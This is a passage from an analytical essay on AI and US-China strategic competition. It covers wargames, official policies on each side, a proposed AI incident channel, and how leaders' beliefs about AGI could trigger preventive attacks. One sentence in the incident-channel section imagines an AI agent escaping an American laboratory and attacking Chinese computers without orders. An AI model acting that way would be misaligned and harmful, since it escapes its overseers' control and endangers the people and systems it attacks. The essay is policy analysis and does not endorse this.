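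An older exercise, Intelligence Rising, is less reassuring. It is a tabletop game played with cards and dice that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games support the worry that runaway competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the organisers' observations of 43 games and found that races were destabilising and that good outcomes usually needed cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. However, the organisers designed the game around a race, so players could be expected to race.

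Most of these exercises have trouble representing China. Americans playing Chinese leaders may do what Americans expect of them, and a written scenario cannot react at all. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran an exercise on cyberattacks, described in its *Red Kraken*, in which members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, could at least surprise its opponents. But past operations include no Chinese reaction to an American breakthrough in AGI, so the agent would also have had to guess how China would respond to one.

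Games like these are more useful for finding questions than for predicting the answers. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The games can show that a government has no way to check a company's claim to AGI, or that an adviser's recommendation depends on one assumption. They cannot reproduce the fear of being responsible for a nuclear war, which seems to have mattered to Eisenhower, or the months of argument before most of the real decisions.

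### What Washington believes

American policy treats AI as a race. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and the president wrote in it that the United States should have unchallenged technological dominance. The plan was mostly about building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulations. Those measures would also make sense in a long commercial competition, so the talk of a race does not mean officials expect one company's model to overpower China.

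Officials disagree about what AI will do. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty about the technology, which left room for "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of future security. OpenAI has an interest in how governments see AI, but this finding does not obviously serve that interest, and it is consistent with the arguments among players in RAND's games.

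Outside government, Jacob Stokes proposed considering strikes on Chinese data centres in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He wanted agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify them. He also suggested stealing China's AGI, but admitted that American intelligence agencies had not organised themselves for technological espionage in decades. Theft would be much less dangerous than bombing, but it would make the United States a technological follower, which is what many Americans accuse China of being.

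In September 2026, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, the name refers to AI in general, because the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as*, 2026).

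Reports differ on how firm the other result, a channel for AI incidents, was. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described it as agreed, while Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, wrote that the two sides had agreed only to discuss it. Such a channel could help with false alarms. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel would help much less if the Chinese government believed the explanation but still feared what the laboratory would build next.

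### What Beijing believes

Chinese leaders publicly emphasise putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The target fits a government that sees AI as something like electricity, where the gains come from spreading it through the economy, and it agrees with Mazarr's reading of the research on Chinese views. But a secret programme aimed at AGI would not appear in a plan for factories and hospitals, so the published policy is only partial evidence.

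Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts in one publication that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that no country can manage the dangers of AI in cyberattacks, biology or autonomous weapons alone. It wanted AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings with the United States. University centres like this one often take part in unofficial talks with Americans, and they may be more conciliatory than China's security services.

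Some American analysts are much more suspicious of Chinese intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a think tank in Virginia, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Xi gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global AI order, and CSIS reads it as a declaration that China means to dominate the United States. That reading goes well beyond the speech as CSIS describes it, since a government can want to write the rules without expecting to control everyone else. Both readings are American opinions, and Chinese calls for restraint would look the same whether sincere or tactical.

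In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing may prefer to be a fast follower, copying American results and using them better. That would explain its attention to practical use. But the policy depends on being able to catch up. If American laboratories became very secure, or if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than spies could copy them, China might no longer be able to do so, and a policy that looks relaxed now could change quickly.

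### Why belief can matter more than fact

Mueller thinks that the speed of progress towards AGI, and even its consequences, matter less for deterrence than what leaders believe about them. This is partly because a government has to decide whether to launch a preventive attack before anyone knows how much power AGI will bring, so it has to rely on estimates.

In Patell and Guest's example, a rival attacks if it thinks the risk of domination is above 30 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 40 per cent will therefore attack even if the technology could never have let anyone dominate, while one that puts it at 10 per cent will wait even if it is about to be dominated. The facts matter afterwards, when they determine whether the attack was necessary and what harm it did.

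The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the clearest recent example of leaders acting on a false belief. American and British leaders said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. Some historians think that the American government wanted to remove Saddam Hussein anyway, in which case the belief was more a justification than a cause. The same doubt applies to all such cases, because leaders who have decided to attack have good reason to exaggerate the threat.

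Mueller finds the record of deterrence somewhat reassuring because wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, and leaders dislike starting one when they know the risks are large. He does not see why disputes over AI should be different unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. But he observes that the major wars that did occur usually happened because clever leaders with fairly good information made bad decisions.

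A change in leaders' beliefs matters most when they are already close to acting. Suppose Chinese leaders would act if they put the risk of domination above 30 per cent. An American company's boast about its next model might raise their estimate from 5 per cent to 10 without any effect, but the same boast could push an estimate of 28 per cent past the threshold. American officials, who cannot see the estimate, would not know that anything had changed.
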